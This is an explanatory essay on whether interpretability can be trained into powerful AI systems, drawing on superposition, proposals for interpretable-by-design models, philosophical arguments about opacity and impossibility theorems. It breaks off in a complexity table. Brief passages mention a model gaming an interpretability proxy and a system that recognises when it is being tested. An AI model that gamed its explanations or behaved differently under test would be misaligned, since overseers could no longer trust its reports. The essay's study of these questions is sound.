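# Can interpretability be trained into powerful AI systems, or is opacity inherent to them?

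## The claim and what it would take to test it

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can correctly determine why a model produces its outputs. Opacity is the lack of interpretability. The most capable AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Their developers can measure how well they perform but can seldom explain, except loosely, why one of them gave a particular answer. Researchers disagree about the source of this opacity. Some think it is inherent to powerful systems, or to neural networks in general. Others think it results from current training methods and that different methods would reduce it.

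In 2026 Guide Labs, a company that builds language models whose outputs a user can trace, argued for training models differently. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) concluded in the company's technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, that the opacity of the strongest present systems "is not a law of nature" if developers can specify, train and scale interpretability as they do other capabilities. In a June post announcing the report under the same title (2026), the company wrote that opacity would then be "not an unavoidable property of powerful AI systems". By 13 August, in *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), it had dropped the condition and asserted the conclusion. The condition ought to stay, because nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting it.

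### How a language model gets its rules

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this, it turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. One part of each layer updates a token's list using the lists for earlier tokens, and another part consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A hidden state is the list of numbers the network holds for a piece of text partway through this process.

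The last step is easy to follow by hand. For each token in the vocabulary, the model has a list of weights as long as the hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state by these weights entry by entry and adds the products to get the token's score, called a logit. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" the hidden state has just two entries, 2 and 1, and the vocabulary has just two tokens. If the weights for "Paris" are 1 and 1, its logit is 3. If the weights for "London" are 1 and −1, its logit is 1. To turn the logits into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives "Paris" a probability of 88 percent and "London" 12 percent.

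The loss for this prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is about 0.13 if the text continued with "Paris" and about 2.1 if it continued with "London". Developers average the loss over an enormous amount of text, use calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to lower that average, adjust all the weights slightly, and repeat. Lower loss means better prediction, so the procedure improves a network's predictions without rewarding it for being easy to interpret.

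So nobody writes the rules that a model learns. OpenAI explains in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) that its staff design the rules of training but not the behaviours that emerge, and that the result is "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". The toy example has the same problem on a small scale. Every number in it is visible and the arithmetic is trivial, yet the 2 and the 1 in the hidden state have no stated meaning. Many other pairs of numbers would have given "Paris" the same probability.

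### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to find out when the individual entries of a hidden state, or individual neurons, fail to stand for one recognisable thing each. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French, and they treat each feature as a direction in the space of possible hidden states. In superposition, a network stores more features than this space has dimensions by using overlapping directions.

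The smallest interesting case has three features and a hidden state with two entries. If the features matter equally and occur equally rarely, the best arrangement is three arrows of length one pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle, at 120 degrees to each other. The network detects a feature by measuring how far the hidden state points along that feature's arrow. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1, and the other two readings are the cosine of 120 degrees, or −1/2. These false signals are called interference. A ReLU turns both negative readings into zero, so the network recovers the input perfectly. When two features are present at once, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the hidden state no longer holds any information about them.

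Whether it helps to store three features in two dimensions as a triangle depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is either present or absent, independently of the others. If each is present 1 percent of the time, a network that gives two features their own dimensions and ignores the third has an average squared error of 0.01, compared with about 0.00015 for the triangle. If each is present half the time, the triangle does slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.50. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their trained networks, which stored only the most important features when features were common and added others when features were rare.

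The first entry of the hidden state responds to all three features, and a reader cannot separate them by examining that entry alone. The toy networks show that training to reduce the loss can be enough to produce superposition. Guide Labs says that nothing in the standard training pipeline calls for it, which is true of the stated objective. If the same holds in large models, this part of their opacity improves performance, and a developer who prevents it should expect some drawback, perhaps the need for a larger network. Elhage and colleagues were very unsure what carries over from toy networks to real ones. A 2025 follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its research on the insides of networks, suggests that whether people can understand a whole network may depend on whether they can ignore the interference.

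### Explaining afterwards, or building for explanation

Most interpretability research uses "post-hoc" methods, which explain a network that was trained without regard to explanation. In a typical method, called probing, researchers record a network's hidden states on many texts, then train a small separate classifier to tell from those states alone whether a text is about sport. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but Madsen and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate probe is compatible with a network that ignores the feature altogether. Another method removes a word from the input and measures how the output changes. But something has to replace the word, and if the replacement never appeared in training, the output may change more because the input is strange than because the word is important.

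Interpretability by design builds the conditions for correct explanation into the data, the architecture or the training objective. For the removed word, the remedy is to blank out tokens throughout training, so that the network learns to treat a blank as an ordinary input that means missing information. Goodfire, another company, calls its version "intentional design" and describes the aim as guiding training by understanding what the network is learning. Design in this sense does not mean writing the rules by hand, an idea Goodfire expressly rejects. Under the usual test for telling the two approaches apart, from *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a method counts as built-in if its interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output.

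After-the-fact methods have the large advantage of not reducing the model's performance, so researchers can apply them to the strongest network they can get. Madsen and colleagues grant that each of these methods can in principle succeed, but they object that ordinary training does nothing to guarantee it. Their own guarantee covers only particular questions, such as which words and concepts contributed to an output. They do not claim that a person could understand the entire model.

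### What "like any other capability" demands

Comparing interpretability with other capabilities sets a high standard. When developers train a model to write code, they can say what they want, which is a program that does what the specification asks. They can turn success into a training signal by running the program against tests and rewarding the model when it passes. They can use fresh tests to check that the model has not merely learned to return the answers that the old tests expected. They can also forecast from small models roughly how much better a large one will be. Interpretability would need a counterpart to each of these. Guide Labs speaks of making it part of the training contract, a stated set of properties that training must deliver and that developers measure alongside performance.

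The hardest part of testing the claim is defining interpretability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers used the word for several different ideas and often called their models interpretable without arguing for it. He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from it. Transparency can itself mean that a person could step through the whole computation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that mathematicians understand the learning procedure well enough to prove things about it. A model can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be harder to step through than a compact neural network. Humans have none of these properties, and we rely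 on the reasons people give.

Lipton also argued that people ask for interpretability when the training objective leaves out something they care about. His example is a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively, and a hospital that used it to decide whom to treat first might have given them less care. This ought to worry anyone who plans to train for interpretability. If people want interpretability because they can't specify everything they care about, it seems odd to propose specifying interpretability itself. But a developer who could never have listed "do not neglect asthma patients" in advance may still be able to specify that a model's explanations must match what the model does, and the explanations would then give someone a chance to notice the asthma problem.

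It also matters what is being explained. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020) distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, with its particular hardware and data. Creel's example of missing run transparency is a balloon-borne telescope in which cosmic rays have flipped stored bits, an error that inspecting the code would not reveal. She argues that one can have any of these without the others, and neural networks are an example. An engineer with the weights and the input can trace every neuron's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly. In Creel's terms, the engineer can see how the code carries out the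 computation, at least for a small network, but lacks functional transparency. Although the learning algorithm is well understood, people who call language models opaque usually mean the algorithm that the network learned, which is not.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that a long explanation is still an explanation, so the full list of weights and sums does explain an output. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and interpretation turns one explanation into another that people understand better. A workable definition of interpretability therefore needs to cover both whether an explanation is correct and whether its reader can understand it. Madsen and colleagues offer a way to check correctness. If an explanation assigns the concept "sport" a contribution of 1.5 to some token's logit, then removing the concept and rerunning the model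 should lower the logit by 1.5, within a stated tolerance. An explanation that passes tests of this kind is faithful, meaning that it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model or its input.

Training also needs a signal, a number that it can push down millions of times without asking a person. The general form that Madsen and colleagues use adds terms to the ordinary loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × interpretability loss

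The factor λ sets how much predictive accuracy the developer will give up for structure. The interpretability loss can only be a proxy for a reader's understanding. For instance, it might penalize the model whenever its "sport" variable disagrees with labels that annotators gave the text beforehand.

A model can score well on a stand-in for interpretability without being interpretable, much as a program can pass its tests by returning memorised answers. Madsen and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The "sport" variable may also carry hidden information about gender, so that the explanation's arithmetic is exact but its label is misleading. Or the residual, the part of a prediction that no concept accounts for, may make up nearly all of it, so that the breakdown into concepts is exact but tells the reader almost nothing. Checking with people does not automatically help, because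 a language model can attach a fluent label to a jumble of unrelated documents, and a person can rate the label as reasonable without asking whether they would have arrived at it themselves. The analogy with coding seems weakest here, because a computer can test whether a program works, whereas interpretability is defined in terms of a reader, and readers are slow, expensive and persuadable.

The remaining requirement is to know how the interpretability penalty, the performance or computing power given up to make a model interpretable, changes with scale. Developers plan large training runs with scaling laws, which use curves fitted to small models to forecast a large model's loss or capability from its size, data and computing power. The interpretability penalty needs a similar curve. Suppose an interpretable model needs 10 percent more computing power than an opaque one to reach the same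 loss. If that figure holds at every size, many developers might accept it. If it doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power, it reaches 80 percent after three such increases, and a demonstration on a small model would have been badly misleading. One also needs to know, separately, whether the explanations get better or worse as the model grows.

### Three readings of "inherent"

People who call opacity inherent to powerful AI may mean that it is unavoidable even in principle, that avoiding it is impractical, or only that current methods produce it by default. Each of these claims has to be tested with different evidence.

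Some writers appear to mean that interpretability is impossible in powerful systems. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) counts any system based on neural networks as "in practice and in principle opaque", and *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) treats opacity as "a structural and enduring property" that comes with the mathematical complexity of models with up to trillions of parameters. Establishing impossibility would take a proof that defines a powerful system and an explanation, and specifies how much time the reader has. Time matters because, as Creel notes, a person could in principle check every line of some very long computations but would die before finishing. If impossibility means only that nobody can hold a trillion weights in mind, it is true, but it is equally true of an enormous linear model, and it leaves open whether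 a reader could correctly learn why the system gave a certain answer. A single clear case of a powerful and interpretable system would refute the claim that interpretability is impossible. Failures to explain ordinary networks after training are much weaker evidence for that claim than they appear, because nobody trained those networks to be explainable.

The reading that interpretability makes models uncompetitive is harder to settle and probably matters more in practice. Gao and colleagues describe a history in which models that were transparent by construction lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reported that forcing more of a network's connections to zero made it easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions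 of nonzero weights remained a challenge. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, however, has argued that simple models do as well as black boxes on some tasks. Testing this reading would require comparing interpretable and opaque models with the same data and computing power, at several sizes, to see whether the gap grows. The standard for "uncompetitive" would still depend on the buyer, since a hospital might accept a loss of accuracy that would make a general chatbot fail in the market.

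If opacity is only the default result of training, changing the training should change it. The direct test is to train otherwise identical models with and without an interpretability objective and compare both their performance and their explanations. Studies of ordinary networks also help, because finding readable structure that no one trained for would mean that the default is less opaque than people suppose. All of these experiments need tests with readers, since a lower score on an interpretability objective doesn't by itself show that people understand the model better.

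Taken literally, "not a law of nature" means only that building interpretability into powerful AI systems is possible. Guide Labs' report goes further and calls an interpretable model of frontier grade (as capable as the best general models of its time) feasible. For that to be true, the added burden of interpretability must stay manageable in models much larger than the company's own, which has eight billion parameters.

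## Arguments that powerful systems must be opaque, and the replies

Several writers have argued on general grounds that no developer could keep the burden of interpretability manageable, or even that no design could remove opacity at all. Most of them had conventionally trained networks in mind, so their premises may not hold for a network trained to be explainable.

### Compression

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott criticized mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding the neurons and circuits (groups of connected components) responsible for each behaviour. Their central argument is that any explanation short enough for a person to use must leave out most of what makes the model good. A leading model's weights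 take up terabytes, while a person can work only with an explanation that fits in short-term memory, perhaps a paragraph or less than a kilobyte. If a kilobyte could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. They add that a short explanation will tend to leave out edge cases, the unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that many of the risks lie in those cases.

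A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8,000 different kilobyte-long texts but 2^8,000,000,000,000 possible one-terabyte files. Nearly all such files therefore have no one-kilobyte description. Trained networks are not arbitrary files, and their weights contain some redundancy. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer along with their connections doesn't change the model's behaviour, so a layer of only ten neurons has about 3.6 million equivalent versions. But this kind of redundancy is tiny compared with the billionfold difference in size, so a paragraph almost certainly could not stand in for a whole frontier model.

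The step from lacking a short summary to being opaque is much less secure. A telephone directory with a billion entries has no short summary, but one line can explain why it gave a particular number for a particular name. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the last answer. A balanced tree with a million endpoints needs only about 20 questions to reach any of them, since 2^20 is roughly a million. A reader can check any single decision, and edge cases are no harder than ordinary ones. But if a model of the same size adds up a million small contributions, none much larger than the rest, even one output has no short list of reasons.

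The number of parts of the model that each output depends on is therefore what matters, and a training objective could influence it. Guide Labs reports that, among its own interpretable models, the larger ones separate concepts more cleanly. The reply is weaker for questions about the model as a whole, such as whether it will ever help someone build a weapon. That question covers every possible input, and explanations of single outputs cannot settle it because somebody must first think of the right inputs to ask about. Mathematicians have proved limits of this general kind for particular definitions of explanation.

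People may still be able to understand a whole system if it divides into parts that barely affect one another. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak, but not negligible, between parts. One of his examples is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Temperatures even out quickly within a room and slowly between rooms. To predict how heat will move between rooms over a day, one can ignore the cubicles and use each room's average temperature.

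Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that meteorologists do not track individual molecules, and they want AI researchers to start with patterns of activity across many neurons. They are therefore not arguing that AI systems are opaque at every level of description.

Neural networks may not be nearly decomposable. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post about the essay, objects that non-linear systems can turn small differences into large ones, making it hard to separate the influences of connected parts. Simon wondered whether the world only appears nearly decomposable because people fail to notice the systems that aren't. Ordinary training doesn't reward a network for dividing into weakly connected parts, and superposition suggests that it often won't. But a developer could reward it, and OpenAI has tried roughly this with networks whose connections are mostly zero.

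The compression argument therefore shows only that people can't hold an entire model in mind. Ordinary training spreads each decision over too many parts for people to follow, but the argument doesn't show whether preventing this would sacrifice too much capability.

### Tacit skill and concepts beyond human reach

Hendrycks and Hiscott also appeal to Polanyi's paradox, that "we know more than we can tell". A driver often cannot explain choosing one parking space over the one beside it. They quote a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago. They argue that people cannot state the rules behind many of their own skills, that frontier models now have such skills and similar complexity, and that nobody should therefore expect to lay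 out a model's reasoning step by step.

This argument confuses the rules for a skill with the reasons for a decision. *On interpretability in AI* (Golubeva 2022) describes a network that classified X-ray images well when they came from the lab that had supplied its training data, and poorly when they came from another lab. Researchers removed parts of the input to see what changed, and found that the network relied largely on the labs' markers in the image margins. Reading X-rays is a very good example of tacit skill, yet the most important fact about this network can be stated in one sentence. The markers weren't the whole explanation, since performance still varied with the image's resolution, the scanner, and the patient's age and ethnicity after the researchers corrected for them.

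Developers can also inspect a network more closely than people can inspect their own brains. People cannot report how they recognise a pedestrian because introspection tells them little about how their brains work. A developer can record every number in a network, change one and run the same input again to see the effect. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, notes that a model with a fixed random seed gives the same output for the same input whenever anyone runs it, which is hard to arrange with a person. The developer can also retrain a network whose reasons turn out to be unreadable. Creel's engineer, who could trace every neuron, illustrates that this access does not guarantee understanding. Still, the comparison with human skill is a reason to expect opacity by default, but it gives little reason to think that opacity would survive a serious attempt to train it away.

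The physicist Matthew Schwartz argues in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) that machines may use some concepts no human could ever understand, just as nobody expects a cat to learn calculus. His example is identifying top quarks, which are unstable particles, from the products of their decay. Physicists traditionally look for signs that theory picks out, such as evidence of another particle called the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated data, without any of that theory, does significantly better. Researchers can extract a handful of simple quantities from the network, but the network always outperforms those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks this remaining advantage is the key to the network's power, and he expects it to grow with time.

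Golubeva replies that people build these machines and can engineer them to explain what they do. Schwartz had compared the 540 billion parameters of Google's PaLM model with the roughly 100 trillion synapses of a human brain, and projected from tenfold yearly growth that models would pass the brain within a few years. Golubeva rejects the comparison because she doubts that a weight and a synapse are comparable units. She also relied on what language models of 2022 could not do, such as write a coherent scientific paper, and that part of her rebuttal no longer holds. Schwartz, who looked forward to reading research by AI systems, was closer to right on that point.

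Her main point still stands, but it does not refute him. Engineers can require a machine to use human concepts, but they cannot make those concepts as good as the machine's own for finding top quarks. If Schwartz is right about where the remaining performance comes from, the requirement would remove exactly that part.

Schwartz's claim could be tested using the breakdown into concepts that Madsen and colleagues use. If he is right, as models become more capable, either the unexplained residual should make up a growing share of their predictions or the models should fall further behind unconstrained ones. He offers one example and a forecast, but no measured trend. Even an explanation with a sizeable residual would have some value, since a physicist could still learn how much of a score came from the W boson and how much had no known source. Schwartz's example supports the claim that interpretable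 systems will be uncompetitive, though when he writes of concepts that are closed to human beings, he seems to be making the stronger claim that interpretability is impossible.

### The bitter lesson

The history of AI seems to support the same conclusion. In a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes from 70 years of research that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that build in human knowledge. Computing power keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and search and learning can use any amount of it. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but its benefits level off and it can eventually hold back progress.

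Sutton draws on four cases from the history of AI. The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks displaced methods that searched for edges and other features chosen by researchers. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

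He does not mention interpretability. His lesson implies opacity only if making a model interpretable means building human knowledge into it. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes close to assuming this. The guide contrasts language models with WordNet, a 1995 database in which people recorded by hand that, for example, "car" and "automobile" are synonyms. WordNet is perfectly interpretable, but the guide explains that developers don't build modern systems this way because they would be far less capable. That is surely true of WordNet, but it leaves out networks that learn from data under a constraint.

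A constraint on form limits how a network computes without dictating what it learns. Convolution, one of the few ideas that Sutton credits modern vision networks with keeping, is such a constraint. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 image to every entry of an output of the same size would take 100 million weights, whereas a 3-by-3 convolution takes nine. Nobody has to specify what an edge or a face looks like. The restriction helps because an object is the same wherever it appears in the image.

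Developers impose interpretability constraints to help people understand the network, and they have no particular reason to expect those constraints to suit the data. Some constraints are also closer to hand-coded knowledge than others. If a developer forces most weights to be zero, training still determines what the remaining weights represent. Requiring the network's variables to match a list of concepts that people drew up beforehand is much closer to what Sutton warns against, so his lesson is a stronger objection to it unless the network can also form its own concepts.

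Goodfire thinks its approach is consistent with the bitter lesson because it puts more computation into training. But Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* also describes how constraints can fail. In its example, a model trained on basic mathematics written in the style of a pirate gets better at mathematics and also learns to talk like a pirate. Removing the part of every update that points in the network's "pirate" direction eventually stops working, because the network learns to represent the same thing in another way. A constraint that works against what the data reward may therefore reduce performance without making the model readable.

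The general method eventually won in all of Sutton's cases, but they don't show how much worse a constrained learner does than an unconstrained one. They do suggest that the interpretability penalty will grow as computing power becomes cheaper, which training runs at several sizes can test. Sutton also observes that time researchers spend on human-centred methods is time not spent on general ones, and those runs would not measure that loss. The bitter lesson is probably the best argument that interpretability is uncompetitive, but it has no bearing on whether interpretability is possible.

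### Essential opacity

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulations, addressed impossibility more directly. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for knowing how the result was produced. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Language models seem to meet this second definition. A model with eight billion weights does roughly eight billion multiplications for each token it writes, and a person who checked one multiplication every second, day and night, would need about 250 years to check those for a single token.

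In *Opacity thought through* (2021), Beisbart criticizes the definition of opacity as the impossibility of knowing every relevant element of a computation. If the elements are large stages, a scientist can often know the result of each. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that all of them are relevant. Even an imagined super-scientist who had checked every step of a simulation might not see how the steps are connected, or be able to say what would have happened if one had gone differently. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition allows opacity to be reduced, which the impossibility definition rules out from the start.

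His analysis also helps identify what ordinary networks lack. Scientists can explain a simulation's result through the physics of the computer, through the computations, or through what the simulation represents. Only explanations of the last kind are short enough for a person to know. For example, the British Met Office's HadCM3 climate model projected a global sea-level rise of 0.44 metres from 1990 to 2100. A scientist can explain that figure by the model's starting conditions, its equations for the atmosphere and ocean, and the fact that the computer solved them well enough. It is still extremely difficult to say how the figure would change if the model treated clouds differently.

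A language model trained in the ordinary way has no comparable description, because nobody wrote equations for what it represents. Interpretability by design can be seen as an attempt to supply such a description. If language models are like climate models in this respect, a successful attempt would make them considerably less opaque, but not fully transparent.

Philosophers have also tried to work out which property of deep networks is enough to make them opaque. One test is to add a single property to a small model that people can follow and see whether they still can. Non-linearity doesn't prevent this, since small decision trees are non-linear and most people can understand a tax system with thresholds. People can also follow models with continuous quantities, or with a few intermediate variables that have no everyday meaning. Size does make a model opaque by this test, because no expert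 could look over a tree with a million branches and say in general why it classifies things as it does. If power requires size, this appears to imply that powerful systems are opaque. But the test requires a general grasp of the model by inspection, and a reader can still check any particular decision made by a tree with a million endpoints in 20 steps.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that policymakers should not accept that some systems are necessarily inscrutable. He attributes inscrutability to choices by the people who control a system. They must have decided that it was fit for some purpose, so they have reasons that others can demand to see. He notes that aircraft systems are complex yet have strong safety guarantees. When an advertising company cannot say why it showed someone a certain ad, he blames a design choice, not complexity.

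Kroll reaches this conclusion partly by defining understanding broadly, to include knowledge of a system's goals, design, inputs and outcomes. He grants that the workings of learned models are generally difficult to understand. A hospital could know the X-ray network's purpose, design and excellent test results without suspecting that it was using margin markers. His paper gives good reason to regard opacity as a default that institutions tolerate, but it does not establish that the developer of a frontier model could remove that opacity without losing capability.

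### Whether interpretability is the right goal

Kroll would put careful design and testing ahead of explanations for each output. The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability should be a requirement at all. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper in *Against Interpretability*, she considers the concept unclear and thinks people want it mainly as a means to other things, such as fairness, which they may be able to get in other ways. She also distinguishes causes from justifications. Someone who explains their answer by describing their neurons firing has not given a reason for it, and neither has someone who traces an input's path through a network. This is a fair warning, but a hospital that wants to know whether its network relies on margin markers is asking about causes, and a plausible medical justification would only hide the problem.

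Shen argues that the ability to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust, and that interpretability is neither. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients come to trust their pacemakers. A weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one, and users must also decide whether to trust an explanation. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote thinks opacity in medicine matters to the extent that it threatens a model's reliability on new cases or the quality of clinicians' decisions when they use it. Sarkar, of Microsoft Research, concedes that explanation may never catch up with the complexity of models but thinks this is less of a problem than it seems, since even an incorrect model with an incorrect explanation can be useful.

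These arguments bear on how much developers should give up to make a model interpretable, not on whether they can train it to be. If testing gives a hospital everything it needs, even a 10 percent increase in computing power might be too much.

Testing also has limits. The X-ray network would have passed any number of tests on images from its original lab, and its fault appeared only when someone tried images from another lab. Shen accepts that interpretability can help when people have not fully specified what they want from a model, and that it may take less data than testing. Tests are also less informative about a system that can recognise when it is being tested. Both difficulties are greater for general-purpose models, because people use them for tasks their developers never thought to test.

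## Mathematical results on what can be explained

Explanations are supposed to fill the gaps that testing leaves, so it matters whether they have provable limits. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several such limits, each for an exact definition of "explanation". Some of these theorems cover every network or every learning method. Others show only that hard cases exist, which is a much weaker claim than that powerful systems must be opaque.

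### Recovering human factors from data

A model would be much easier to read if each of its internal variables tracked one thing that people have a word for. Researchers call such a representation disentangled, and many hoped that a network with the right objective would find one without labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the data alone are not enough to find one. They assume that a few independent factors generate the data and that the learner sees only the data.

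Imagine a program that draws pictures of a ball. Two independent numbers control each picture: z₁ sets the ball's size and z₂ its brightness. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

u = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The variables u and v are each normal with mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, which means they are independent because they are a rotated pair of normal variables. So u and v have the same distribution as size and brightness. A second program could draw u and v at random, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and produce the same pictures equally often. Someone who sees only the pictures, however many, cannot tell which program made them. But u and v have no everyday meaning, since raising v by 1 makes the ball both about 0.7 units larger and 0.7 units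 brighter.

The general proof uses the same trick, converting each factor into a normal variable, rotating these variables, and converting them back. It works for any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution. Infinitely many rotations are suitable, so infinitely many sets of factors fit the data equally well.

The theorem covers every method, however powerful, that learns from unlabelled data without built-in assumptions about the model and the data. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a good assumption could exploit. For instance, statisticians can recover independent factors from a linear mixture if the factors are not normally distributed, but they have no comparably general result for non-linear mixtures.

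A label can also distinguish z₁ from v. Suppose someone labels each picture by whether its ball is above or below average size. The sign of z₁ predicts this label perfectly, whereas the sign of v is right only 75 percent of the time. The theorem therefore supports putting labels or structure into training, which is what interpretability by design proposes.

A developer can sometimes reward the added structure in training without giving up any accuracy. In the earlier toy language model, the hidden state was (2, 1), and the weights were (1, 1) for "Paris" and (1, −1) for "London". Rotating all three by 45 degrees gives a hidden state of about (0.71, 2.12) and weights of about (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0). The logits are still 3 and 1, so the loss is the same, but now the first entry affects only "London" and the second only "Paris". This doesn't work everywhere in a network. ReLU acts on each neuron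 separately, so rotating the neurons' outputs is not just a change of description.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six methods that add a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random starting point. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. The penalties mostly reduced the correlation they targeted, which was between the variables the models sampled during training. But the averages of those variables, which researchers use as the representation, generally became more correlated. An expanded version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer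 and colleagues, 2020), also reports that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree.

### Several explanations for one network

The ambiguity remains even when researchers can see the whole network. For example, suppose a network should output yes when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One pair of its neurons computes ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(a + b − 1), and the network subtracts twice the second from the first, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. Another pair computes ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), whose sum has the same values. The network adds the two results and outputs yes if the total is at least 0.5.

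One researcher deletes the second pair and concludes that the network counts the inputs and corrects for counting both. Another deletes the first pair and concludes that the network checks whether one input exceeds the other. Each remaining pair gives the same answers as the full network on all four possible inputs.

A stricter test matches the variables of a proposed algorithm to parts of the network, swaps the contents of those parts between two runs, and checks that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. But several algorithms can pass this test perfectly on the same network, and one algorithm can match several parts of the network equally well.

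How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If people only need to predict or control the output, competing explanations that both allow this may be good enough. In the example, though, both explanations are incomplete, and the removal test that Madsen and colleagues propose shows this. When exactly one input is 1, each pair contributes 1 to the total, so deleting the first pair lowers the total from 2 to 1. A researcher who thought the first pair produced the whole output would have predicted 0. A developer can avoid some of this ambiguity by making the output a sum of separate contributions, because the architecture then fixes how much each part adds, though people can still disagree about what each part means.

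Feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for an output, has a similar provable weakness. Popular attribution methods are complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the output for a neutral input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that complete methods which also treat sums of models consistently can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how a model behaves near an input.

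One input is enough to see why. Take two models:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 4 ReLU(x) − 6 ReLU(x − 0.5)

The functions f and g both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Since x is the only input, a complete method must give it a share of 1 for both functions. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 while g falls to 0.8. A user who takes a positive share to mean that increasing x would raise the output is right about f and wrong about g.

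The theorem applies only to families of models flexible enough to include both f and g. Neural networks meet this condition, but linear models don't, because the share determines a linear model's slope. The theorem also limits only what a user can conclude from the attribution alone. Running the model at x = 1.1 answers this question immediately, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that running a model repeatedly can work better than elaborate attribution methods once the user has a definite question.

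### How hard explanations are to compute

Running a model on every possible case is infeasible when a question leaves many inputs open. With 100 open yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^100 cases, or about 10^30. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked which questions can be answered faster, for models that take a list of yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. They count a question as easy if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

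Most of the hard questions relate to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists think that no such method exists, but this assumption, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

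| Question about one decision | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that reverses it? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
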